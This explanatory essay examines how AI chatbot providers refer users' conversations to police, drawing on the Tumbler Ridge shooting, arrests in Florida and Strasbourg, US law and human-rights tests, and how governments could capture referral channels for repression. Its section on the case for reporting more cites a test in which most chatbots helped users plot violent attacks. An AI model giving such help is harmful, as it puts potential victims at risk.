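# How AI providers can share user information with authorities without serving political repression

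## What a referral channel is and how a state can capture it

A provider is a company that runs an AI service and stores its users' conversations. Its referral channel is the set of people, rules and systems through which it passes information about users to public authorities. The provider shares some of this information in response to official requests and the rest on its own initiative. In August 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disclosed in a post on mental health that it may report users whom its reviewers judge to be an imminent threat to others. Al-Sibai covered the post for the news site Futurism. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

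The stored conversations contain much more than threats. Christakis (2026) observes in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that people confide in chatbots as they once did only in a doctor, a lawyer or a diary. A government that wants to know who is organising a strike, who has lost faith in the official religion or who plans to leave the country could find answers there. A referral channel is captured when those in power use it for their political ends.

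Some states have already sought this kind of information. In 2022 the UN human rights office reported that governments had used surveillance tools against critics. Its main example was Pegasus, a program that breaks into phones, whose known targets included at least 189 journalists and 85 human rights defenders. Pegasus has to break into each phone separately, whereas a captured referral channel would draw on records that a company has already collected and sorted.

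### The stages of a referral

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) divides a referral into five stages: conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use. A Florida case reported in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) went through all five in four days.

According to the arrest report, on 26 September 2026 a woman wrote to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had got a new gun. At this point only she and Anthropic had the messages, and nobody had assessed them. She later told investigators that she used AI like a diary.

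Detection came next. Investigators wrote that Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content. OpenAI describes its own system more fully in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). It uses classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and tools that match files against known material. The text stays inside the company during detection, but the company now uses it to look for danger as well as to answer the user. The provider decides what the software looks for, so anyone who can influence that choice can influence every later step.

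Then a person reads the conversation. At OpenAI, trained staff look at the flagged exchange, the text around it and the user's behaviour over time, and they can dismiss the case, ban the account or escalate it. OpenAI investigates a small share of cases further using "structured criteria", which it has not published. The provider still makes the decision. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from six large US companies and found that only OpenAI states that humans decide whether to refer. The finding covers what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. In the Florida case, according to the investigators, a human team at Anthropic reviewed the messages before reporting them.

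A referral sends user information outside the company. The provider chooses the recipient authority, the state body that first receives the report, and how much to send, whether an excerpt or the whole conversation with account details. It cannot take back what it has sent. In Florida, the deputies who arrested the woman and the detective who took over her case worked for the office she had allegedly threatened. That is ordinary in county policing, but the same arrangement is more worrying when the offended party is a minister who controls the police.

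After a referral, the state decides how to use the material. Prosecutors filed a felony charge on 30 September under a Florida statute on written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. The purpose had shifted from preventing harm to punishing the author, and Anthropic had no formal say in the change. The authorities may also pass the material to another agency or country, which is known as onward transfer. Cheon and colleagues propose that a court should review the matter afresh before a state uses a referred conversation to punish someone for the conversation itself. They address the proposal to legislatures because a provider cannot impose such a condition on a prosecutor.

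### Three kinds of disclosure

User data reaches the state in three ways, and they differ mainly in who first suspects the user and who checks the suspicion.

In a proactive referral, the provider reports a user without any request from the authorities. The suspicion comes from the provider's own scanning, and no judge or outside official reviews it before the provider sends the report.

A binding government demand starts with police or prosecutors who already suspect someone, or at least have a crime to solve. They obtain a warrant, a court order or a subpoena (a formal order for records that often needs no judge), and the provider must comply or contest the demand in court. Under OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests, US authorities need a warrant or its equivalent to obtain the content of conversations, while a subpoena can be enough for other account information. The demand must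 also identify the account unambiguously and name a time period. OpenAI tells the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids notice or there is an exceptional circumstance, such as danger to someone.

In an emergency request, officials ask for user data without a court order, saying that someone's life is in danger. The provider may refuse. OpenAI asks the official to describe the emergency, explain why there is no time for legal process, and show how the data would help prevent the harm, then decides case by case. So a company lawyer or safety team member, probably in a hurry, does the checking that a judge would otherwise do.

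OpenAI reported receiving 224 requests for non-content data, 75 for content and 10 emergency requests in the second half of 2025. It disclosed data in 62 of the content cases and one of the emergencies. For the first half of 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 non-content, 146 content and 28 emergency requests. OpenAI made over 200 referrals of its own in a single quarter, more than the number of content requests it received in the preceding six months. Both figures are tiny for a service that a tenth of humanity uses every week, but OpenAI appears to share conversations more often through referrals, which no court supervises, than in response to content requests.

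### What the Stored Communications Act allows

Most large providers have their headquarters in the United States, so the federal Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets many of the ground rules. The Act, codified as *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, bars companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public from knowingly divulging the contents of customers' communications, or giving their account records to a government body, unless an exception applies. The most relevant exception here lets a provider disclose to a governmental entity when it believes in good faith that "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. This exception covers both proactive referrals and emergency requests, and it permits disclosure without requiring it. Other exceptions cover the customer's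 consent, the protection of the provider's own rights or property, and material the provider obtained inadvertently that appears to relate to a crime.

To compel disclosure, the state needs a warrant for recent contents under a separate section of the Act, but a weaker order is enough for some older or remotely stored contents. In *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, Pell and Salgado (2026) want Congress to replace these rules with a single warrant requirement. One federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of stored email, according to Best Lawyers' summary of the case.

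These rules probably cover chatbots, but the question isn't settled. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that prompts and responses are "contents" just as search queries are, and notes that federal investigators cited the Act when they sought a warrant for ChatGPT data. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) found no federal ruling on whether users keep a constitutional expectation of privacy in their chat histories. If a court held that the Act did not apply to chatbots, its ban on disclosure would not protect their users, who would depend much more on company policy.

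Even where the Act applies, it provides little oversight of voluntary disclosures. Each year, the Attorney General must report to Congress the number of accounts from which the Department of Justice received emergency data. That count excludes data that providers send directly to state and local police.

### Four routes of capture

A state can capture a referral channel by making dissent a crime and then serving the provider with an order that is valid under the state's own law. Yahoo complied with such an order when it gave Chinese authorities account data that helped convict the journalist Shi Tao.

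A state can also capture a referral channel through informal pressure, without issuing an order that anyone could challenge. Officials can hint at a lost contract, a withheld licence or trouble for local staff. The US government and Anthropic had a dispute in 2026, reportedly in part because the company wanted to keep its AI from being used for mass domestic surveillance. That dispute was about the use of models, not user data, but it shows that a government and a provider can clash over limits on surveillance.

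An impostor who sends a forged request, or an employee who secretly works for a government, bypasses the provider's judgment. OpenAI has banned accounts whose operators posed as law firms and US officials, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), and an impostor could use the same disguise to send a provider a forged emergency request.

The last route is gradual widening, in which a channel built for one purpose takes on others. Congress has widened the Stored Communications Act. In 2001 it allowed providers to disclose the contents of communications in an emergency if they "reasonably" believed that someone was in "immediate danger", and in 2002 it dropped "immediate" and required only a good-faith belief.

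Widening of this sort is not yet capture, and each step had a respectable reason. Congress had terrorism in mind, and OpenAI had a massacre in mind when it told the Canadian government in February 2026 that it had made its referral criteria more flexible. But the staff, software and habit of reporting remain in place, so a later government needs only to add a category, perhaps "extremism" or insults to officials. Widening is the hardest route to resist because no one ever asks the provider to do something wholly new.

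A state need not be a dictatorship to use any of the four routes. A provider's home state, the country whose law governs its headquarters, is better placed to use them than any foreign government. It can compel the whole company, not just a local office, and forbid it to discuss the order, and it is often a large customer. Independent courts help a good deal with disclosures that pass through them, but proactive referrals and emergency requests do not go through a court. Democracies have other checks, including public opposition by companies. Anthropic could oppose its government in public, and downloads of Claude surged afterwards, as Pfefferkorn notes. A company can't do this if its executives face arrest for a public refusal.

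Foreign governments also act outside their own territory. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations against opponents at home and abroad. The company took the evidence to indicate a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

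### The human-rights test

International law offers a way to tell a legitimate disclosure from one made through a captured channel. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds most of the world's states, prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy. *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2014), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), explains that the article has no list of permitted exceptions. UN bodies have therefore drawn a four-part test from case law and related principles.

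Legality means that a law must authorise the interference and specify in detail the circumstances that permit it. A law that conflicts with the Covenant does not count, so a clear and properly enacted ban on criticising the president fails. The interference must also serve a legitimate aim, such as protecting life. Necessity means that no milder step would achieve that aim; for a chatbot user, a milder step might be a warning or a closed account. Proportionality means that the benefit must justify the extent of the intrusion, so a credible threat in one conversation may justify sending that conversation but not two years of the user's history. The burden of proof lies with the government, and *Legal Constraints* quotes the 2014 report's requirement that it "demonstrate that interference is both necessary and proportionate".

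The test binds states, not companies. This leaves a gap when a provider reports a user proactively, because the state has not requested anything, though the test still applies to what the state does with the report. Some providers have voluntarily adopted part of the test. OpenAI's policy is to answer legal demands only where they are consistent with international human rights norms, but the policy does not cover reports the company makes unprompted.

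### Too narrow, too wide, too obedient

A channel that reports too little will miss attacks. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Nobody can be certain that a report would have prevented the deaths, but a defence of privacy that offers no way to handle such cases will not persuade many people, and it should not persuade them.

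A channel that reports too much does harm that is harder to see. Cheon and colleagues warn that reviewers may mistake fiction, jokes or venting for threats, so that people who have done nothing wrong are investigated, and that users who need help may stop asking for it. They support the second warning with a fairly close analogy, the fall in views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of US surveillance in 2013.

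A referral channel that complies too readily with official requests has a different fault from one that reports too much. A provider might set a very strict threshold for its own reports and still hand over a dissident's conversations to any official who fills in the form correctly. Measures that help with one fault can worsen another. A fast emergency procedure saves lives when the emergency is real, but it also helps an impostor who invents one. Published criteria let users foresee and contest a report, but a hostile government can also use them to word its request.

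Providers also face more pressure to report than to hold back. A missed attack has named victims and brings an inquiry and headlines. A wrongful report may leave no public trace, because Christakis found that the criteria, volumes and error rates are almost entirely out of view, and a person in a political prison is badly placed to complain to the company. Left to themselves, providers will probably drift towards reporting more.

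No single threshold for referral can be right everywhere, because the harm a report does depends on who receives it. A message that leads to a welfare visit in one country may lead to a long prison sentence in another. Cheon and colleagues analysed 27 documents and found none in which a company stated that its referral criteria differ by the user's country.

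## Deciding which conversations are reported

A provider cannot stop a politically controlled police force from misusing a report, but it can decide which reports the police get by setting a threshold, the conditions a conversation must meet before staff refer it. If the threshold covers only planned attacks on people, a government that gains control of the reporting channel learns about people who wrote of attacking someone, whereas a threshold covering "unlawful activity" exposes anyone who wrote of breaking the government's laws, including a law it passed last week against its critics. The threshold also affects earlier stages, because engineers build detection software to find what it describes.

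### Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user described scenarios of gun violence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI's software flagged the account, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. The company banned the account but did not contact the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later told the Canadian government that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which its threshold for reporting required.

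Accounts differ on who made the decision. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026) reports that staff debated the matter and decided against a report, while The Decoder attributes the decision to management. According to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), lawyers for the victims allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the global affairs team overruled them. That team handles public relations and political relationships. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claims false and said that the investigators and the legal department report to him.

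The allegation is unproven, but it illustrates a weakness in how a company might organise referrals. A government would pressure the team whose job is to stay on good terms with it, so that team is poorly placed to decide whom to report, whether the pressure is to report less or more.

In February 2026, eight months after OpenAI chose the milder step of banning the user, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where she killed five students and a teacher, injured about two dozen other people and killed herself. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had kept using ChatGPT through a second account, which its system for spotting returning offenders had missed. OpenAI gave that account to the police.

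O'Leary's letter of 26 February announced a looser threshold for referrals. OpenAI had revised its criteria with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and policing, and a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before staff could refer the conversation. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria if it discovered the account today. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and a periodic review of the levels at which its software raises a flag.

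O'Leary dated the work with the experts to "several months ago", so some of the loosening may have come before the killings. Nothing in the letter indicates that anyone reviewed the accounts staff had closed under the old rule. A provider that changes its threshold after learning something should probably review recent cases that fell just short of the old one, because the people involved may still pose a threat.

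The new wording is also vaguer. In its April 2026 safety notice, OpenAI kept the condition of an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, but added that staff allow for cases where there may be "potential risk" of such violence. A reviewer under pressure could apply "potential risk" to many angry conversations.

Cheon and colleagues argue that the threshold for reporting was the deciding factor in the case, because OpenAI's software had found the June conversations and its staff had read them. They are right about the first account. But OpenAI failed to detect the second account, so changing the threshold would not have helped there.

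### The Florida arrest

Anthropic, by contrast, did report the Claude user who wrote in September 2026 that she would shoot up a Florida sheriff's office. The published accounts mention a target and a means (she wrote that she had got a new gun) but no date. A reviewer who required all three would not have reported her. Anthropic's reviewer decided that the threat was credible, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026).

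Constantin notes that Anthropic had not commented publicly as of early October, so outsiders cannot tell whether the gun, the named building or something else in the conversation most influenced its staff. The company's published terms do little to clarify this. Its privacy policy allows disclosure to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property", and its consumer terms reserve a right to report users at its "sole discretion".

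On the published facts the referral looks defensible, though the woman may not have intended to attack anyone. When police arrive before any attack, it is almost impossible to tell whether one was coming, and so whether the referral was correct. Choosing a reporting threshold therefore requires some estimate of what happens across all users, because single cases are a poor guide.

### How many reports would be mistaken

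Attackers are so rare among users that even very accurate software mostly flags people who are not planning an attack. Suppose a service has a billion users, of whom 100 are planning one. If its software catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.01% of everyone else, it flags 90 planners and about 100,000 other people. A provider that sent every flag to the police would wrongly report about 1,100 people for each planner it reported. These figures are illustrative, as providers do not publish their own.

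Human review makes the reports much more accurate. If reviewers keep 90% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones, they report 81 planners and about 1,000 other people. The chance that a reported person is a planner rises from under 0.1% to about 7.5%, or one in 13. Nineteen planners go unreported, ten because the software missed them and nine because a reviewer dismissed the flag.

| Assumptions | Planners reported | Others reported | Planners as a share of reports |
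|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Software and human review | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| Reviewers keep only 0.1% of false flags | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Ten times as many planners | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |
| Looser threshold: software catches 95% and wrongly flags 0.1% | 86 | 10,000 | 0.8% |

The looser threshold in the last row finds four or five more planners than ordinary review does, but it also adds 9,000 people who plan nothing. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but the pattern holds as long as planners are very rare. Careful reviewers improve accuracy more than a slightly more sensitive classifier does, though reviewers strict enough to match the third row would probably also dismiss more real planners.

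Review on this scale is affordable. At ten minutes a case, 100,000 flags would take about 17,000 hours, or roughly eight people working for a year. The 1% error rate is less certain, because the harmless conversations that reviewers see are the ones that looked alarming enough for the software to flag, and those are the hardest to dismiss. OpenAI's 200 or so referrals in the third quarter of 2026 don't show how accurate its own reviewers are, since the company gave no baseline, as Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*.

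The thousand others are not a random group, and this matters for political repression. People write violently about whoever has power over them, so police, ministers and soldiers will come up often, and some of the false reports will concern users who are furious with the government but would never hurt anyone. A decent police force will visit such a person and close the file, but a security service looking for opponents would find the list of reported users useful even if it contained no attackers.

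### What the companies' rules permit

That whole calculation depends on what staff are looking for, and companies are vague about this. In October 2026, Cheon and colleagues tried to find out by comparing companies' public policies with a set of conditions for a justified referral. They started from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information always moves within a context that has its own norms. A patient expects a doctor to consult a specialist about an illness but not to tell the patient's employer. The theory describes each flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the condition under which it moves. Changing any of these creates a new flow, which needs its own justification.

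The paper starts from the baseline that a provider uses a conversation only to answer the user, and that any other use needs a reason. It acknowledges that this is a moral choice, not a finding about what users expect. It borrows conditions from three bodies of American law that let people break confidentiality to prevent harm: the federal health privacy rules, the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act and California's rules for psychotherapists.

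The result was eight criteria. Five concern the decision to refer and the choice of recipient:

- Severity: the conversation shows a risk of serious harm to someone's life or physical safety.
- Imminence: the harm is about to happen.
- Identifiable target: it is apparent which person, place or group is at risk.
- Judgment: a human decides on the basis of facts in the conversation, and the company has published which kinds of fact count.
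- Appropriate recipient: only risks to others go to the police, while self-harm goes to crisis services.

The other three cover the quantity of data sent, its later use by the state and notice to users.

Severity and judgment are "required", so a referral that lacks them cannot be justified. Imminence and an identifiable target are "presumptive", so a company may refer a conversation without them only under a narrow exception that it has published beforehand. The choice of recipient is only "recommended". These labels partly follow the law. All three bodies of law require serious harm, for example, but only California's rules require an identifiable victim. All three also require imminence in some form, but it is labeled presumptive because an absolute rule would miss users who describe preparations without giving a date.

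Three evaluators, who also wrote the study, then read the six companies' 27 documents. They left out the criterion on later use, which only a state can meet, and judged notice before and after a referral separately. That gave eight judgments per company, or 48 in total. Working independently, the three agreed on 40. After settling how to treat conflicting documents, they judged seven again and ended up agreeing on 41, deciding the rest by two votes to one. This is decent consistency, but the evaluators used the same guidelines, and they note that agreeing on how to apply a guideline doesn't make it sound. The evaluators disagreed most about how far companies limit the data they send.

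The table gives the main grounds for sharing that they found.

| Company | Narrowest ground | Broader grounds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Rights and property, public safety, breaches of its terms or the law |
| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury | Crimes against the company, its staff or customers; rights and property |
| Meta | Risk of death or imminent bodily harm | Suspicious or illegal activity, rights and property |
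| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person | Serious harm to property; reports at its sole discretion |
| xAI | Personal safety of any person | Rights and property |
| Google | Safety of users or the public | Rights and property |

OpenAI is the only company whose narrow ground limits referrals to risks of violence, and whether it does depends on which of its documents prevails. The narrow ground is in a safety notice from April 2026, while broader grounds are in its US privacy policy, which OpenAI updated in September without adding the April criteria. Cheon and colleagues found no company that states which of its documents prevails. They found that OpenAI had limited its referrals to imminent violence if the specific notice took priority, but that no company had if the general policy did. They first gave priority to the general policy and later switched to the specific notice, so the study's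 most favourable result for any company depends on their choice.

OpenAI's privacy policy allows it to share more than its safety notice describes, which is useful to a government that wants more reports. An official can informally ask for information about troublesome users without asking the company to break a promise, and an employee who wants to refuse needs a rule to cite. Cheon and colleagues propose adding a sentence to the privacy policy stating that unprompted reports of conversations follow the safety notice. OpenAI could easily do this if it is willing to give up the wider power.

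### Testing the wording on a banned march

Some wordings of a reporting rule are much easier for a state to stretch than others. Suppose a government bans a march against a rigged election and lists the organisers as terrorists. A student uses a chatbot to draft leaflets, plan the route and work out how many people it would take to block the road outside parliament.

Under a threshold of "unlawful activity", the provider would report the student, since the march is illegal. "Public safety" gives the same result if the provider accepts the government's stated reason for the ban. Under "extremism", the authority that keeps the list decides what counts, and the organisers are on the list. "Rights and property" sounds narrower but could still cover the march, because a blocked road costs shopkeepers money and the marchers may paint slogans on a wall. Under a threshold of serious physical violence,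 the reviewer asks whether anyone plans to hurt somebody. Nobody does, so the provider doesn't report the conversation, regardless of whether the word "terrorist" is used.

A threshold based on violence stays fixed because a legislature cannot change whether an act is violent. If a provider's threshold refers to the law instead, a parliament can widen it overnight by banning a leaflet, even though the provider's policy stays the same. The violence threshold is also easier for reviewers to apply. A reviewer in California can judge fairly well whether a message describes an attack, but not whether a gathering in a distant country needed a permit.

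Each of the six companies publishes at least one ground for disclosure that it could interpret to cover the student, but there is no evidence that any of them would do so. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it would prohibit many such disclosures.

A violence threshold can still fail. A government can argue that the march will lead to violence, and a reviewer applying a phrase like "potential risk" may find that hard to answer. The threshold should therefore cover harm that the user, or someone the user is helping, intends to inflict, not disorder that officials predict. If engineers load an official list of terrorist groups into the detection system, it will flag the student anyway, and the student's protection will depend on a reviewer who knows to ignore the state's label. If one marcher writes about making petrol bombs to throw at the police, the threshold is met. The provider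 then has to consider that user and that message, but the state still has no legitimate interest in the rest of the march.

A provider that reports only violence against people will not report plans for a burglary or for setting fire to an empty warehouse. The victims of these crimes suffer real losses, but police can still investigate in the ordinary way and bring the provider a warrant. Excluding these crimes is reasonable because it keeps the criminal codes of nearly 200 states out of the referral rules.

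### The case for reporting more

The strict threshold of June 2025 missed the Tumbler Ridge attacker. The New Republic's *AI chatbots supercharging digital radicalization* argues that companies' categories of threat become vague and reactive when a lone individual drifts towards violence. This criticism has some merit even without hindsight, because a person who is radicalising may write for months without naming a date. By the time the danger is plainly imminent, the police may have only hours to act, or no time at all.

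Another argument draws on the rules for therapists. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that conversations with AI might deserve the same confidentiality as therapy. Ryan Calo, a co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, replied that confidentiality does not necessarily hold when harm is pending, according to the lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026). The legal scholar Lior has proposed a narrow duty for AI companies modeled on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case that requires therapists to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim when a patient seriously threatens violence.

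The comparison with therapists is a good argument for acting on serious threats but a weak one for a low reporting threshold. California's statute on the therapist's duty requires a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist also knows the patient and can ask follow-up questions, while an AI company's reviewer is reading a stranger's messages.

Providers may also have more responsibility than a telephone company, because a chatbot can help plan an attack. The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids* describes a March 2026 test in which CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate asked ten chatbots for help plotting one. Across 720 responses, the chatbots assisted about 80% of the time on average, giving details such as campus maps and advice on weapons. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI typically refused. These results are a strong reason to make chatbots refuse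 but a weaker reason to report more users, since a refusal reduces the danger without sending anyone's name to the police.

Critics also object to who sets the threshold. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that only those who profit from the technology get to examine its safety systems. He wants the law to require reports of violent threats. Lawsuits already put pressure on companies to report. Families of seven Tumbler Ridge victims sued OpenAI in April 2026, and the province of British Columbia and thirty people who were at the school sued in September, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. All of them fault OpenAI for failing to alert the authorities.

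The arithmetic alone does not refute these arguments. In the illustrative figures, the looser threshold caught four or five more planners. If each would have killed as many people as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did, it might save around 36 lives but lead to 9,000 mistaken reports. Many reasonable people would accept that tradeoff in a country with decent police, but far fewer would elsewhere. So the disagreement is partly about facts that nobody has published, such as real error rates, and partly about how the police will treat innocent people who are reported.

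### An exception for concrete preparation

Several proposals try to catch more attackers without making every conversation reportable. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* summarises one from New York University's Center on Tech Policy. Human reviewers would refer only credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence to the authorities. Below that level, the provider would decide how to handle content that is concerning but not clearly illegal, and it could direct some users in crisis to 988, the American crisis line. The law would impose no general duty to monitor users, but providers would have to publish an escalation policy and follow it.

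The framework's best idea is to separate what a provider does itself from what it tells the state, because most worrying conversations call for a warning, a closed account or a crisis line rather than a report. The phrase "clearly illegal" is less safe outside the United States, for the same reason as "unlawful activity". The framework would probably not have led OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025, if OpenAI was right that it saw no credible and imminent planning.

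Cheon and colleagues would keep imminence and an identifiable target as the normal requirements for a referral, with one exception. A provider may refer a user without a known target or date if the conversation concretely shows means and preparations, such as getting a weapon or scouting a location, and a human confirms both an intent to attack and a realistic possibility of carrying it out. In their examples, a provider should not refer someone to the police for writing "I want to kill them" in a rage, with no means or preparation, but should refer someone who writes that they will attack a particular person tonight with a knife they have. Someone who has bought a gun for an attack but has not chosen a place or date falls under the exception. If a user threatens to kill their family and then themselves, the provider should refer the threat to the family to the police and the risk of suicide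 to crisis support.

This exception is better than OpenAI's flexible criterion, though both respond to the same failure. OpenAI lets staff refer a user who has not discussed a target, means or timing, and it has not published what evidence is required instead. Cheon and colleagues warn that its wording may extend referral to what users might do, rather than what their conversations show they are planning. The exception requires evidence of something the user has done when there is no date, which is harder for a government to stretch. The student planning the march has also scouted a location and bought supplies, but without an intent to attack anyone these are ordinary preparations.

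The Florida case involved a named target and a gun but no date, so it fits the exception fairly well if the reviewer had grounds to think the woman meant it. Tumbler Ridge is harder to place. The exception would not have covered the June 2025 conversations if they contained only scenarios, but it would have if the user also described getting hold of weapons. The lawsuits refer to "gun violence activity and planning", which could mean either. OpenAI has challenged an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). It has since lost an attempt to keep the chat logs secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, so it may become possible to check what the user wrote.

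If a company publishes the exception, a careful attacker could read it and avoid mentioning a gun. Cheon and colleagues would have companies publish the facts that decide a referral but not how the software detects them, which limits the damage. The loss is also small because the attackers most likely to study a policy page are the least likely to confide in a chatbot whose provider is known to report people. In return, a published rule gives reviewers a definite standard to apply and lets everyone else notice when the company departs from it.

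## Choosing which country's authorities are told

Once reviewers decide a conversation meets the threshold, the provider has to choose which authorities to tell. In the Florida case, the user and the sheriff's office she threatened were in the same county, so the choice was easy. It is harder when the user, the target and the provider are in different countries.

Suppose a man who fled to Germany from a dictatorship tells an American company's chatbot that he will kill a minister back home. Police in the dictatorship can protect the minister, but they can also arrest the man's brother. The FBI, probably the agency the company knows best, can neither reach the man nor protect the minister. The company should report the threat to the German police, who can reach him and are likely to treat him fairly.

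Companies publish almost nothing about how they choose which country's authorities to tell. Cheon and colleagues found that Google and xAI name no recipient. The other four companies refer only in general terms to law enforcement or government agencies. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown of its 200 or so referrals in the third quarter of 2026, so outsiders can't tell how many concerned people abroad. According to Rijo, the company plans to start publishing community safety reports in early 2027. These could easily include a count of referrals by country.

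### The Strasbourg arrest

One case that crossed a border became public. According to Particle.news' *FBI Flag of ChatGPT Threat Leads to RAID Arrest in Strasbourg*, a 37-year-old man asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an agent of the CIA, Mossad or the DGSI, France's domestic intelligence service. The FBI alerted French authorities through Pharos, a government website for reporting illegal content. RAID, an elite French police unit, arrested him on 3 April 2026. Officers searched his home and found no weapon. Prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. The Strasbourg prosecutor said the man had a history of psychiatric problems, and he was taken from custody to hospital against his will.

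Accounts differ on who found the conversation. Particle.news credits FBI investigators, while Christakis, in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, treats it as a case of the provider referring a user to the police. The second version is more plausible, because there is no public sign that the FBI can search ChatGPT conversations itself, and OpenAI has reported at least one other user to the bureau. That user was a Florida man who described a detailed plan to murder his ex-girlfriend, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026). So OpenAI probably flagged the Strasbourg conversation and told the FBI, which told Pharos. If the FBI did find it unaided, the case is much more serious, because a state agency would be reading chats without asking the company.

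It is debatable whether this was a good referral. The man was asking how to get a gun, so he apparently didn't have one, and his target was any agent of three services. He would probably have fallen outside the exception for concrete preparation that Cheon and colleagues propose. An armed raid on a mentally ill man can also get someone hurt or killed. But he was ill enough for compulsory treatment, and police would have struggled to justify ignoring such a message if he had found a gun. French prosecutors then reviewed the evidence and dropped the criminal case. Prosecutors who answered to the security service would probably not have done so for a man who talked of killing one of its agents.

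Under OpenAI's policy on government requests, users in the European Economic Area receive their service from an Irish company that operates under Irish law. If French police had asked for this conversation, they would normally have had to go through a channel between governments and obtain Irish legal process. Instead, it seems the information reached them through the United States, and no court in any of the three countries had to approve it.

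### Why reports go through the home state

Part of the explanation is legal. The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act covers only disclosure to a "governmental entity", which the Act defines as a federal, state or local body in the United States. An American company can therefore give the FBI text that it may not be able to give the police in Strasbourg. To give it to foreign police directly, the company would need another legal basis, such as the user's consent through its terms of service, or the argument that the Act does not cover chatbots or its foreign subsidiary. The FBI also has staff in embassies who know which foreign office to call, whereas a company's safety team may not.

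Instead of reporting first to the home state's police, a provider could contact the local police directly, as OpenAI has promised to do in Canada, or report to an independent clearing house that checks each report and passes it on. The choice determines who can stop a report, send it elsewhere or use it for another purpose.

| Route | Who can block a report | Who can redirect it | Who can reuse it |
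|---|---|---|---|
| Home state's police | The provider, then the home state's police | The home state's police, who choose the foreign agency | Police in both countries, and agencies they share it with |
| Direct contact with local police | The provider only | The local police | The local police, and agencies they share it with |
| Independent clearing house | The provider, then the clearing house | The clearing house | The police who receive it, and the clearing house's host state if copies remain there |

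Reporting through the home state's police adds a second check, since the FBI can decline to pass a name to a government it distrusts. But whom the FBI trusts depends on American foreign policy, so a friendly autocracy may receive names that an unfriendly one would not. The FBI can also keep the report, so a foreigner who has never visited the United States may acquire an American police record that affects a later visa application. Cheon and colleagues found no company that states a limit on how authorities may use a referred conversation. If the home state is itself in political trouble, this design gives it reports on people all over the world.

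Governments can also share information through prosecutors. In May 2026 the US Justice Department sent Paris prosecutors unrequested information, according to a Tribunal de Paris (2026) statement about a deepfake website. Gendarmes arrested the site's alleged administrator on 10 June. Prosecutors keep case files, so a defence lawyer has some chance of finding out where the evidence came from. This route suits an investigation that can take weeks, but it is too slow for a threat to kill someone tomorrow.

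Direct contact is faster and doesn't involve the home state. At the request of Canadian ministers, O'Leary promised in February 2026 to provide points of contact so that information reaches Canadian police quickly when OpenAI makes a referral. It is unclear whether they exist. British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI never delivered promised safety reforms, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), but the allegation may not concern the contact points.

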